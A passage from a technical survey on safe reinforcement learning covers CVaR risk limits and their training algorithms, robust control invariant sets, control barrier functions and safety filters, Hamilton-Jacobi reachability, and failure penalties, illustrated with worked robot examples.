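Many papers define CVaR as the average loss of the runs beyond the VaR. This works when losses vary continuously, but it goes wrong when many runs share the loss at the cutoff. B's VaR at 5% is 0, and 99% of its runs lose exactly 0. *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2023) averages over losses strictly above the VaR, which would give 100 for B. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) also includes losses equal to the VaR, which covers every run and would give 1. Both papers go on to assume normally distributed costs, for which the two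 versions agree. In the lecture slides *Safe RL*, Petrik (2023) warns that this definition is incorrect for discrete outcomes.

The correct average takes only as much of the lump as it needs to fill the share α. The definition that Majumdar and Pavone (2017) use in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* does this by averaging the VaR over all tail levels τ from 0 to α:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ VaR(τ) dτ

For B, VaR(τ) is 100 for τ below 1% and 0 from 1% to 5%, so the average is again 20.

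### CVaR as a minimum

Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that needs neither the VaR nor special treatment of lumps:

CVaR(α) = min over z of { z + E[max(L − z, 0)]/α }

One can think of z as money the operator sets aside before the run. Any loss beyond this reserve costs 1/α times its size, so at α = 5% each uncovered unit costs 20. Adding one unit to the reserve costs 1 and saves, on average, 20 times the probability that the loss exceeds the reserve. This lowers the expected total cost as long as that probability is above 5%, so setting the reserve at the VaR minimizes that cost.

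For policy B and a reserve z between 0 and 100, the expression is z + 0.01 × (100 − z)/0.05 = 20 + 0.8z. Its minimum is 20, at z = 0. A negative reserve gives 20 − 19z, which is larger. For policy A and a reserve between 0 and 10, the expression is z + 0.1 × (10 − z)/0.05 = 20 − z. This falls to 10 at z = 10, and any larger reserve gives a larger value.

The formula contains only an ordinary expectation, so an algorithm can estimate it from sampled runs and search for the reserve and the policy together. For a fixed z, the algorithm only has to find a policy that reduces the average excess over z.

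### CVaR as protection against wrong probabilities

CVaR is also the worst average loss that an adversary can cause by changing the probabilities of the outcomes. The adversary may multiply each probability by at most 1/α, which is 20 at α = 5%, and the probabilities must still sum to one. For policy B, the adversary raises the chance of losing 100 from 1% to 20% and lowers the probability of a harmless run to compensate, which gives an average loss of 0.20 × 100 = 20. For policy A, a factor of 10 is enough to make every run lose 10.

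On this reading, a CVaR limit also guards against underestimating the probability of bad runs. If B's CVaR is 20, its average loss stays at or below 20 even if the designer has underestimated the probability of every bad run by a factor of up to 20. Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) used this kind of robustness in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*. They trained policies for simulated robots with a limit on the CVaR of the shortfall in reward. These policies performed better than those of other methods when the researchers disturbed the dynamics or the observations.

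But the factor of 20 applies to the probability of a whole run, and errors in single steps multiply. Over the G1's 500 steps, the limit covers a model that underestimates each transition probability by about 0.6%, since 1.006⁵⁰⁰ is about 20. An error of 1% per step can change the probability of a run by a factor of 145. The adversary also cannot add an outcome that has zero probability in the model, because multiplying zero by 20 gives zero.

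### What a CVaR limit implies about probability

If the CVaR at level α is at most c, then the loss exceeds c with probability at most α. This is because CVaR(α) averages the VaR over tail levels up to α, and none of these values is below VaR(α). Hence VaR(α) ≤ CVaR(α) ≤ c, and VaR(α) ≤ c is equivalent to the chance constraint. The converse does not hold. Policy B exceeds a loss of 10 in only 1% of runs, so it meets a 5% chance constraint at c = 10, but its CVaR is 20.

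CVaR can therefore give a conservative upper bound on a probability, as Cantelli's inequality does. B's CVaR is at most 50 for every α of 2% or more, so B loses more than 50 in at most 2% of runs. The true figure is 1%, and Cantelli's inequality gave a bound of 4%. A's CVaR never exceeds 10, so A never loses more than 50, whereas Cantelli's inequality gave a bound of 0.4%.

For yes-or-no failures, a CVaR limit is just a stricter chance constraint. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the probability of failure p is below α, the CVaR is p/α. With α = 5%, keeping the CVaR below 0.2 therefore means keeping p below 1%.

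Also, the implication is about the true CVaR, and a learner has only an estimate of it. On Tangri and Calliess's battery task, limiting CVaR in training did not keep the failure rate within the allowed limit.

### Axioms for a robot's risk

Majumdar and Pavone give the most general argument for CVaR. They adapt it from finance, where similar reasoning preceded bank regulators' switch from VaR to CVaR. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires each robot's owner to pay a deposit before deployment, to cover repairs, accidents and other costs. The size of the deposit is the robot's risk. They propose six axioms that any sensible rule for setting the deposit should satisfy. CVaR satisfies all six, and the table compares it with VaR and another popular rule, the mean plus a multiple of the variance.

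| Axiom | What it requires of the deposit | VaR | Mean plus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A robot that never costs more than another, whatever happens, needs no larger deposit | Yes | No |
| Translation invariance | A fixed fee raises the deposit by exactly that fee | Yes | Yes |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit | Yes | No |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits | No | No |
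| Comonotone additivity | If two robots' costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit is the sum | Yes | No |
| Law invariance | Only the probabilities of the costs matter, not which events cause them | Yes | Yes |

Majumdar and Pavone say that the mean-variance rule satisfies only law invariance. It also satisfies translation invariance, because adding a constant to every outcome changes the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.

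The mean-variance rule, which minimises the mean cost plus its variance, can choose the worse of two controllers. Suppose there are four equally likely disturbances. The first controller's costs under them are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second's are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller's cost is never higher and is lower under one disturbance, but its mean plus variance is 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75, compared with 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375 for the second. The rule picks the second controller because variance penalises a cost below the mean as much as a cost equally far above it.

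VaR fails only subadditivity. Suppose several robots follow policy B independently. Each has a VaR of 0 at the 5% level. The combined loss of five robots also has a VaR of 0, because the chance that at least one falls down the stairs is 4.9%. With a sixth robot that chance rises to 5.9%, and the combined VaR becomes 100. An agency that set deposits by VaR would require nothing from six separate owners but 100 from one owner of all six. CVaR satisfies subadditivity. The six robots together have a CVaR of about 103, less than the total of 120 from six separate deposits of 20.

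The first four axioms in the table define the coherent risk measures, and every such measure is a worst-case average over some set of probability distributions. The adversary with the factor 1/α chooses from one such set. A measure that satisfies all six axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail levels, for instance half the CVaR at 5% plus half the CVaR at 100%.

This last result means that the axioms admit both the expected cost, which is the CVaR at 100%, and the worst possible cost, which is the limit of the CVaR as α shrinks to zero. The axioms therefore do not exclude the risk-neutral criterion of expected cost, which Majumdar and Pavone find hard to justify for self-driving cars, and they give no reason to prefer a particular tail level. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the measure from how people judge risk in the application at hand.

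Majumdar and Pavone also doubt that all six axioms suit low-level control. Subadditivity rewards diversification, as when one robot can make up for another's failure. But a humanoid's cost might add a penalty for a leaning torso to a penalty for looking away from a target. The robot cannot perform the two tasks separately, so it is unclear what separate deposits for them would mean. Majumdar and Pavone ask whether designers should drop subadditivity and comonotone additivity in such cases. Without those two axioms, the argument against VaR fails, since VaR satisfies the other four. The argument against the mean-variance rule still holds, because it rests on monotonicity. The deposit interpretation also assumes that costs are measured in money, which suits the costs of a delivery fleet better than a count of unsafe steps.

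### Learning from the worst runs

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, introduced what became the standard way to train a policy against CVaR. Written for losses, the gradient is

∇CVaR(α) = (1/α) · E[ max(L − VaR(α), 0) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The learner collects a batch of runs, sorts them by loss and estimates the VaR as the smallest loss among the worst fraction α of runs. It then makes the actions in each of those worst runs less likely, with a weight equal to the amount by which the run's loss exceeds the estimated VaR. Suppose α is 5% and the five worst of 100 runs lose 80, 60, 50, 45 and 40. The estimated VaR is 40, and the weights are 40, 20, 10, 5 and 0. The other 95 runs have weight zero because a small change in their losses would not change the average of the worst 5%.

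The gradient of conditional value-at-risk has an advantage over the gradient of a failure probability, which uses only runs beyond a fixed threshold. A run that narrowly avoids the threshold can still be among the worst 5% and so provide information. But the estimate is noisy because it uses only about αN of N runs, while Tangri and Calliess show that the size of the true gradient does not depend on α. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) report that sample efficiency falls by a factor of 1/α compared with training on the average. At α = 5%, a learner would need about 20 times as many runs.

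More runs do not help if the worst runs all lose the same amount. Policy A loses 10 in 10% of its runs, so in a typical large batch the worst 5% all lose 10. The cutoff is also 10, so every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change. The true gradient is zero too, because if the policy bumped into furniture in 9% of runs instead of 10%, the worst 5% would still all lose 10. Greenberg and colleagues call such a stretch of equal losses in the tail a tail barrier. They calculate that if 25% of runs share the lowest result, a learner with α = 5% and batches of 400 runs has less than a one in ten million chance of getting past the barrier in a million updates.

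The learner may then never use its own successes, which they call "blindness to success". In their Guarded Maze, an agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses a point per step. The short route passes a zone where, in 20% of runs, a guard takes away 32 points on average. The short route has the best average score, but the long route has the best CVaR. Early in training, as many as 90% of runs reach neither the target nor the guard, and these runs all get the same low score. A run that reaches the target by the long route is not among the worst 5%, so the standard method discards it.

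Greenberg and colleagues start training at α = 100% and lower it gradually, so that the learner uses all its runs at first. They also sample difficult conditions more often, such as mazes with a guard who imposes a large penalty, and adjust the weights to correct for this. Their method learned the long route, which standard CVaR training did not. In a driving task, it kept a safe distance from the car ahead, while training on the average led to an accident and standard CVaR training led to an excessive distance. The sampling step requires some control over the training environment, so it is possible in a simulator but usually not on a real street.

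### Critics that estimate the tail

Another group of methods learns from every step with a critic, a neural network that predicts the future reward or cost of an action in a given state. The method of Yang and colleagues, worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), adds a safety critic to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that reuses past experience and encourages varied actions. The safety critic predicts the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the future cost. If the cost is normally distributed, its CVaR is

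CVaR(α) = μ + k(α) · σ

with k(α) about 1.75 at 10%, 2.06 at 5% and 2.67 at 1%. A multiplier like the one for expected costs rises while this estimate is above the limit.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that drives to a goal past a hazardous area. Each step in the area costs 1, and the limit is 15. They trained each method three times and evaluated it in 300 test runs:

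| Method | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO, limit on average cost | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, limit on average cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met its limit on the average, but the worst 30 of its 300 runs accounted for 99% of the total cost and were far worse than the worst runs of unconstrained SAC. It was trained only three times, so one bad policy could explain this. Still, the result is a measured example of the problem that policies A and B illustrate, an acceptable average with a severe tail. WCSAC with α = 10% brought the average of the worst 10% below the limit, though it also had the lowest return in the table.

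Assuming a normal distribution can make the estimate badly wrong. For policy B, with mean 1 and standard deviation 9.95, the formula gives 21.5 at a tail level of 5%, close to the correct 20. At 1% it gives 27.5, while the true CVaR is 100. The formula also lacks the property that Majumdar and Pavone defend with their example of two controllers. At α = 10% it gives 4.46 for the controller whose cost is never higher and 4.21 for the other, although the true CVaR is 4 for both. The axiomatic arguments for CVaR therefore don't apply to an algorithm that limits this estimate.

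Kim and Oh keep the normal distribution but replace the multiplier, which they say makes training unstable. Their method, trust-region CVaR (TRC), changes the policy only slightly in each update, so that they can estimate the new policy's costs from the old policy's data. They prove an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR but drop the term that grows with the size of the change, so the condition they enforce is no longer a strict bound. They report that TRC achieved 1.93 times the performance of earlier methods and satisfied the constraints in all experiments.

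A second paper, *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023), extends TRC to data from older policies. The score is the total reward divided by one plus the number of violations. On simulated walking and navigation tasks, the new version had higher scores and fewer violations than the other methods, but so did a variant that limited only the average cost. The version with CVaR at 12.5% had fewer violations than this variant on three tasks and about as many on two, and the variant scored higher on one. Much of the improvement therefore came from reusing data.

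Kim and Oh also tested policies on the Jackal, a real wheeled robot, among obstacles. In ten runs, both versions of TRC had no violations, while CPO, which limits the average cost, had a failure. Ten runs are too few to establish a low failure rate. WCSAC and the algorithm of Ying and colleagues were not tested on the Jackal because their robots stayed at the starting position in simulation. Standing still keeps the CVaR of the safety cost low, so these comparisons have to include reward.

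Some methods learn more about the distribution of outcomes and choose, at each step, the action with the best CVaR from there on. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) cites counterexamples by Lim and Malik in which this does not lead to the policy with the best CVaR for the whole run.

### Using quantiles to learn from every run

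In January 2026, Luo and Delage proposed a way to use all runs without assuming a normal distribution, in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*. They start from the fact that CVaR is the average of the VaR over tail levels up to α. The VaR has its own version of the Bellman equation, so a critic can learn it step by step from every run.

The critic predicts a range of quantiles of the remaining loss from each state. For each run, the algorithm draws a tail level between 0 and α and looks up the corresponding VaR in the starting state, say a loss of 30. If the first step loses 5, the threshold for the remaining loss becomes 25 (ignoring discounting). The new tail level is the critic's predicted probability that the remaining loss from the new state exceeds 25, say 8%. The algorithm uses these levels to judge each action in the run and adds the resulting gradient to the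 standard CVaR gradient, with a weight that can shrink to zero during training.

Luo and Delage compared methods with only 20 runs per update, so the standard gradient used two to four runs at a time. They trained each method ten times on three tasks:

- In a maze, the shortest route crosses a cell with a large random reward or penalty. The standard method failed to learn a reasonable policy. A rival called return capping earned high returns but did not always find the safe detour, although it had the VaR of the best policy as an input. The new method found the detour quickly and kept to it.
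- In a lunar landing task, touching down on the right half of the ground adds random noise to the reward. Only the new method learned to land on the left almost every time, and it had the best CVaR.
- In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the noise applies on one side of the track. The standard method avoided that side but learned slowly. Two rivals achieved high returns without consistently avoiding it. The new method combined high returns with consistent avoidance.

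The method therefore learns cautious behaviour faster and more reliably from small batches. The tasks suit the purpose because Luo and Delage altered them to make the cautious choice easy to recognise, and left out two common walking benchmarks where it is not. The method optimises the CVaR of the reward and does not enforce a separate safety limit. It is still an open question whether its quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point.

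All these methods deal with the CVaR of a cost or reward accumulated over many steps. For a machine in continuous operation, the frequency and severity of costly periods may matter more. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead minimises the CVaR of the cost of a single period once the system has settled into steady operation. The learner keeps an estimate v of the VaR. After each period it raises v by a small step times 1 − α if the cost exceeded v, and otherwise lowers v by the same step times α. The estimate settles where costs exceed it in a share α of periods. The learner then treats v + max(cost − v, 0)/α, the expression from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, as the cost of the period. This lets it learn from a single unbroken sequence of periods. The proof covers convergence only to a locally optimal policy, and only once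 the learner is close to it. The criterion does not depend on how bad periods are grouped. If each step is a period and all the bad steps are equally costly, a humanoid that stumbles 20 times for one step each has the same long-run CVaR as one that falls once and lies there for 20 steps.

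## Keeping the state in a set it never has to leave: positive invariance

Limits on average cost, on a probability or on CVaR apply to the losses of a policy's runs, while positive invariance applies to the states themselves. The humanoid that leans forward by 0.49 radians and is tipping fast has not broken a limit yet, but it is about to. To guarantee that the robot never breaks its limits, an engineer has to find a smaller set within those limits that excludes such states, and keep the robot inside it.

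Control theorists write x for the state, u for the action and w for a disturbance, and distinguish between these sets:

- A set is *positively invariant* if, under a given policy, no run that starts in the set ever leaves it. Many papers say "forward invariant".
- A set is *control invariant* if every state in it has some available action that leads to another state in the set.
- A set is *robust control invariant* if every state in it has some available action that leads back into the set whatever the disturbance, as long as the disturbance stays within a stated bound. The controller picks the action before it knows the disturbance.

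Much of control theory defines safety as positive invariance, also called forward invariance. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) call a system safe with respect to a set if the set is forward invariant, and *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) uses the same definition.

### A balancing robot in one dimension

Suppose x is the tilt of a balancing robot in degrees, and that it changes from one step to the next by

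x′ = 1.2x + u + w

Without correction, the tilt x grows by 20% per step. The motor can correct it by at most 1 degree per step (|u| ≤ 1), and the allowed set is |x| ≤ 5.

Without disturbances (w = 0), the whole allowed set is control invariant. At the edge, x = 5, full effort gives 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5, so the robot can hold its tilt. At smaller tilts, less than full effort is enough. But control invariance only means that some available action keeps the robot in the set. Under a policy that never uses the motor, the robot leaves the allowed set from every starting tilt except zero.

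Now add gusts of wind with |w| ≤ 0.3. Full effort at x = 5 can end at 5.3, so the allowed set is not robust. To find the largest tilt b that the robot can hold, assume the worst gust and require that the next tilt is no larger than b:

1.2b − 1 + 0.3 ≤ b, so 0.2b ≤ 0.7, so b ≤ 3.5

The largest robust control invariant set is therefore |x| ≤ 3.5. A tilt of 4 is well within the limit of 5, but steady gusts of 0.3 drive it through 4.1, 4.22, 4.36, 4.54, 4.74 and 4.99 to 5.29 at the seventh step, even with the motor at full effort. At x = 4, the robot therefore has no action that guarantees its safety, though it may still stay within the limit, since full effort in still air reduces the tilt to 3.8.

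A set can be too small to be robust control invariant. The set |x| ≤ 0.2 fails because a single gust can move a perfectly upright robot by 0.3. An interval |x| ≤ b is robust control invariant exactly when b lies between 0.3 and 3.5.

A largest robust control invariant set always exists because, as *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) notes, the union of such sets is also robust control invariant. Each state in the union can use the action that worked in its original set.

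### Nagumo's condition

In continuous time the state moves along an unbroken path, so it can only leave a set by crossing the boundary. Mitio Nagumo gave the corresponding test for positive invariance in 1942. *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (2020) states informally that a closed set is positively invariant exactly when the velocity at every point on its boundary is directed inwards or along the boundary. Ames and colleagues report that other mathematicians rediscovered the condition several times.

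In the example, the change per step is x′ − x = 0.2x + u + w. If we treat this change as a velocity, Nagumo's condition at the upper edge is 0.2b − 1 + 0.3 ≤ 0, which again gives b ≤ 3.5. The condition must hold for every permitted gust, and *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) cites a robust version of the theorem for this case.

To apply the test, engineers usually describe the set by a function h that is non-negative inside it and zero on the boundary. The set is then invariant if h does not decrease at any boundary point, provided the slope of h is nonzero there. For example, if h(x) = x³ and the state moves left at speed 1, the rate of change of h is −3x². This is zero at the boundary x = 0, so the test appears to succeed even though the state leaves the set. Corners also cause difficulties, and the humanoid's allowed set has them wherever two limits meet,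 such as maximum roll and maximum pitch.

In discrete time, the engineer must check every state in the set, not just the boundary, because the state can jump over the boundary in one step. For example, a policy that uses full effort at x = 3.5 but pushes the wrong way at x = 3 satisfies the condition at the boundary and still sends the robot from 3 to 4.6.

### Computing the largest set

For most systems nobody can read the answer off an inequality, but a recursion can approach it. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite Time Reachability*, studied the version with bounded disturbances. Start with the allowed set X. Remove every state from which no action guarantees that the next state is in X. The removal may leave other states without a safe successor, so repeat the test with the smaller set:

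R₀ = X, Rᵢ₊₁ = the states in X with an action that leads into Rᵢ for every permitted disturbance

Rᵢ contains the states from which the controller can guarantee i safe steps. If a round removes no states, the remaining states form the largest robust set.

For the balancing robot, each round shrinks a set |x| ≤ b to |x| ≤ (b + 0.7)/1.2. Starting from 5, the bounds are 4.75, 4.54, 4.37 and so on, approaching 3.5 but never reaching it, so the recursion never ends. Stopping early leaves a set that isn't invariant. After six rounds, the set still contains x = 4, from which the robot can guarantee only six safe steps.

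*On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets* (2022) contrasts this with a recursion that works from the inside out. It starts with a small robust set and adds the states from which the controller can reach it in one step. Every intermediate set is then robust. The table gives the bound on |x| for both recursions, with |x| ≤ 0.3 as the small starting set:

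| Rounds | From outside (not robust) | From inside (robust) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 4.75 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 2.21 |
| 10 | 3.74 | 2.98 |
| 20 | 3.54 | 3.42 |

Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, found a way to stop the first recursion safely. They plan for slightly stronger disturbances than the real ones and stop when two successive sets differ by no more than this extra amount. If we plan for gusts of 0.4 instead of 0.3, the bounds shrink towards 3.0, and the recursion stops at the eighth round with |x| ≤ 3.465. This set is robust against the real gusts and covers 99% of the largest one. Their other method returns a set that contains the largest one, but it exceeds the limits on state and action by an amount the designer can make as small as desired.

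Bertsekas also found systems for which the recursion gives the wrong answer even in the limit, because they can stay in the allowed set for any number of steps fixed in advance, but not forever. This cannot happen with finitely many states and actions, or with continuous dynamics and closed, bounded sets of states, actions and disturbances.

### Barrier functions and safety filters

A controller that knows a robust set still has to pick an action at every step. A barrier function h is non-negative exactly on the set to be kept, and the controller limits how fast it may decrease. In continuous time the condition is

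rate of change of h ≥ −r · h

where r > 0 is a constant that the designer chooses. (Papers usually write α, which here means the tail level, and allow any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) Deep inside the set h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary h is zero and may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition. Ames and colleagues explain that older versions did not let h decrease anywhere. This is stricter than necessary, because the system could then never move closer to the boundary.

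The discrete-time counterpart is h(x′) ≥ (1 − r) · h(x), with r at most 1. For the balancing robot, take h(x) = 3.5 − |x|, the distance to the edge of the robust set. With r = 0.5 the robot may use up at most half of the remaining distance in one step, and with r = 1 it may use up all of it. The worst gust is already included in these limits on the action:

| Tilt x | Permitted actions, r = 1 | Permitted actions, r = 0.5 |
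|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | all |
| 1 | all | at most 0.75 |
| 2 | at most 0.8 | at most 0.05 |
| 3 | at most −0.4 | at most −0.65 |
| 3.5 | only −1 | only −1 |

A safety filter applies these limits to another controller, for instance a learned policy. At each step it takes the proposed action and finds the closest action that meets the barrier condition:

minimise |u − u_proposed|² subject to the barrier condition

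Suppose r = 0.5 and the tilt is 3. If the policy proposes −0.8, the filter passes it on unchanged. If the policy proposes −0.2, a gust could raise the tilt to 3.7, so the filter replaces the action with −0.65. In continuous time, if the velocity depends linearly on the action u, the condition is also linear in u. The filter then only has to solve a quadratic program, as in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026). This is a standard problem that computers solve quickly. Ames and colleagues list applications to cars, quadrotors, teams of robots and walking robots.

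The filter depends on a correct set. If a designer uses the allowed set, with h(x) = 5 − |x| and r = 1, the filter works as long as the tilt is at most 4.75. Beyond that, no action within the motor's range meets the condition. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) address this conflict between safety and actuator limits in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For linear systems with limits that are linear in the state, they compute the region where the filter has a solution and give conditions under which it continues to have one.

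Ames and colleagues point out that if the barrier condition also holds outside the set, where h is negative, it forces h to rise, so a system that noise has pushed out returns. At a tilt of 4, full effort brings the balancing robot back in still air but not against gusts of 0.3. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a filter that ignores disturbances still keeps the state in a somewhat larger set. For example, a filter built for |x| ≤ 3 in still air, with r = 1, keeps the robot within 3.3 in gusts. The same filter built for |x| ≤ 3.4 fails, because a gust can carry the robot to 3.7 and the motor is too weak to return it from there.

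A filter can also interfere with the task. For example, a robot may head straight for a goal behind a round pillar. The filter removes the part of its motion that points at the pillar, and if no other motion remains, the robot stops permanently. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, as well as filtered systems that circle endlessly or drift away without limit. All of these can happen inside the invariant set, because invariance guarantees only that the system stays in the set.

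### One step at a time, for all time

The main argument for invariance is that checking single steps gives a guarantee for all time. If every state in a set has a next state in the set, then a run that starts in the set is still there after one step, therefore also after two, and so on indefinitely. The guarantee doesn't depend on a horizon, and no risk accumulates over the steps. By contrast, per-step limits on the probability of failure must become stricter as the horizon grows to keep the same overall limit.

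Bertsekas proved that a controller can keep every run that starts in a set inside it forever if and only if the one-step test removes no state from the set. Ames and colleagues give a similar result for barrier functions. If some controller keeps a closed, bounded set with a smooth boundary invariant, then the function h that describes the set meets the barrier condition for some permitted rate of decrease.

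The largest robust set also identifies all the safe choices. Rungger and Tabuada note that any controller that respects the limits forever must, at each state, pick an action that leads into this set whatever the disturbance. For the balancing robot, these actions are in the column for r = 1. A filter that enforces this rule blocks an action only if it could take the robot to a tilt from which staying within the limits cannot be guaranteed. The designer can choose among the remaining actions for speed, comfort or energy use, and can replace the policy without repeating the safety analysis. The filter can also run during training, when the policy is still poor.

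### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Another way to find the largest set is to compute how badly things can go from each state. Let g(x) measure the violation at a state. For the balancing robot it is |x| − 5 outside the allowed set and 0 inside. The value V(x) is the largest violation that the worst disturbances can cause when the controller does its best:

V(x) = max { g(x), minᵤ max_w V(x′) }

This resembles the Bellman equation for expected cost, but it takes the maximum over the run instead of summing over the steps. The states with V = 0 form the largest robust set. For the balancing robot, V is zero up to a tilt of 3.5. Starting from x = 4, the violation reaches 0.29 at the seventh step and keeps growing.

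The continuous-time version of the equation is a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, and the method is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The usual way to solve the equation is to divide the state space into a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points and one with six needs a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that engineers have used the grid method on systems with at most six variables, whereas learned controllers often deal with more than 20.

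Their survey therefore concentrates on methods that learn V from experience, with a neural network in place of the grid. One such method uses the update

V(x) = (1 − γ) · g(x) + γ · max { g(x), minᵤ V(x′) }

for systems without disturbances. The discount factor γ < 1 ensures that repeated updates converge to a single solution. According to Ganai and colleagues, researchers have trained policies with this value function on simulated robots with 18 state variables.

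Discounting makes the edge of the invariant set harder to locate. Let g be 1 outside the allowed set and 0 inside, and suppose the gust always pushes outwards with strength 0.3. If the robot must leave the allowed set after k steps, its state has value γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, the value is 0.48 at x = 4, where the robot has seven steps left, but only 0.05 at x = 3.51, where it has 28. At x = 3.5 the value is 0. A network with an error of 0.05 cannot reliably distinguish 3.51 from 3.5, so a learned set is an estimate until someone has proved it correct.

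Several methods in the survey use the value function to switch between the learned policy and a fallback controller. The policy acts as long as the value indicates a large enough safety margin, and otherwise the fallback controller takes the safest available action.

### When a penalty is enough

Many designers of reinforcement learning systems just add a large penalty for failure to the task loss, without using a barrier function or a filter. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) asked when such a penalty is enough to keep the system in the largest control invariant set, which they call the viability kernel.

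They answer that, for deterministic systems, a finite penalty suffices if failure always occurs within some fixed number of steps T after the state leaves the kernel. When the penalty is above a certain threshold, every optimal policy of the penalised problem avoids failure from every state where this is possible, and has the lowest task loss of all policies that do so. Raising the penalty further changes nothing.

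The threshold follows from comparing the worst safe future with the best unsafe one. If the task loss is between 0 and m at every step, staying safe forever costs at most m/(1 − γ) in discounted loss. An action that leaves the kernel leads to failure at most T + 1 steps later, when the discounted penalty p is still worth at least γᵀ⁺¹p. Leaving can therefore never pay if

p > m / ((1 − γ) · γᵀ⁺¹)

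This is a simplified form of the threshold that Massiani and colleagues derive. With T = 50, the threshold is 167m for γ = 0.99 and about 2,160m for γ = 0.9. A learner with the lower discount factor needs a much larger penalty because it gives little weight to a failure 50 steps away. The threshold depends on the task loss, the discount factor and the time to failure, which is rarely known. This may be why designers find no penalty that works for every task.

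Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When they rewarded only the exact target state, at rest at the right height, any positive penalty worked. When they rewarded every height close to the target, whatever the speed, the satellite could earn reward while moving too fast to avoid failure, and the penalty had to be 111 times the reward for one step. A different task signal, which penalised high speed and thruster use, required a penalty of at least 136.

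The assumption that T has an upper limit fails for the balancing robot. If the gust is always 0.3, the robot leaves the allowed set after 28 steps from x = 3.51 and after 41 steps from x = 3.501. This time grows without limit as the starting point approaches 3.5, so neither T nor the threshold has an upper limit. Massiani and colleagues obtain a limit for the satellite by dividing its states into a grid. They defend the assumption by arguing that smooth models often predict unrealistically long times to failure.

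The result also depends on a risk budget of zero. In one example, a system can stay where it is for no reward or take a reward of 1 and then fail, and the budget allows it to fail with probability 10%. The optimal policy always fails if the penalty for failure is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10 all policies are equally good, so no penalty makes the policy that fails with probability 10% the only optimal one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found the same difficulty with limits on averages. The difficulty disappears when the budget is zero because the problem becomes an unconstrained one, restricted to states in the kernel and actions that keep the system there.

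Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to carry over to systems with disturbances if the kernel is replaced with its robust version. They leave open whether the theorem holds for neural networks, where changing the values outside the kernel also affects those inside.

### Turning a budget into a set

An invariant set can also enforce a limit on total cost if the state includes the remaining budget z, as in the conversion from cumulative to per-step constraints in the survey by Wachi, Shen and Sui. The limit then becomes a requirement to stay in the set where z ≥ 0.

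This is again only an allowed set. In the electric car example of Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, z is the charge in the battery. A car that has 3 units left and needs 4 to reach the nearest station has not broken a limit yet, but it will if it has to drive there. The policy has to learn to stay in the states where the car has enough charge to reach a station.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a learning method in *Sauté RL* (short for "safety augmented"). The learner receives both the ordinary state and z. Its loss at each step is the usual task loss while z is non-negative and a large constant n once z is negative. Any standard algorithm can then train on the modified problem. If n were infinite, a policy with a finite expected loss would respect the budget with probability one. With a finite n, the method only approximates this, since an optimal policy may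 still exceed the budget with a sufficiently small probability.

Sootla and colleagues tested the method on simulated pendulums, a robot arm and navigation tasks, with five training runs per method and generally 100 test runs per policy:

- On the task of swinging up a pendulum, the modified versions of three standard algorithms never exceeded the budget in testing. Algorithms that limit the average cost did.
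- On a double pendulum, the algorithms with an average limit learned to be careful from some starting positions and careless from others. They met the limit on average but exceeded it in many runs. The modified algorithm had the best overall result.
- On the harder navigation tasks, the modified algorithm exceeded the budget in a few runs and had a worse average task result than the algorithms with an average limit, which broke the budget regularly. A CVaR limit was a competitive substitute there but failed on the robot arm.

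Sootla and colleagues describe the pendulum policies as safe with probability one, but passing all 100 test runs shows only, at 95% confidence, that a policy fails in no more than about 3% of runs.

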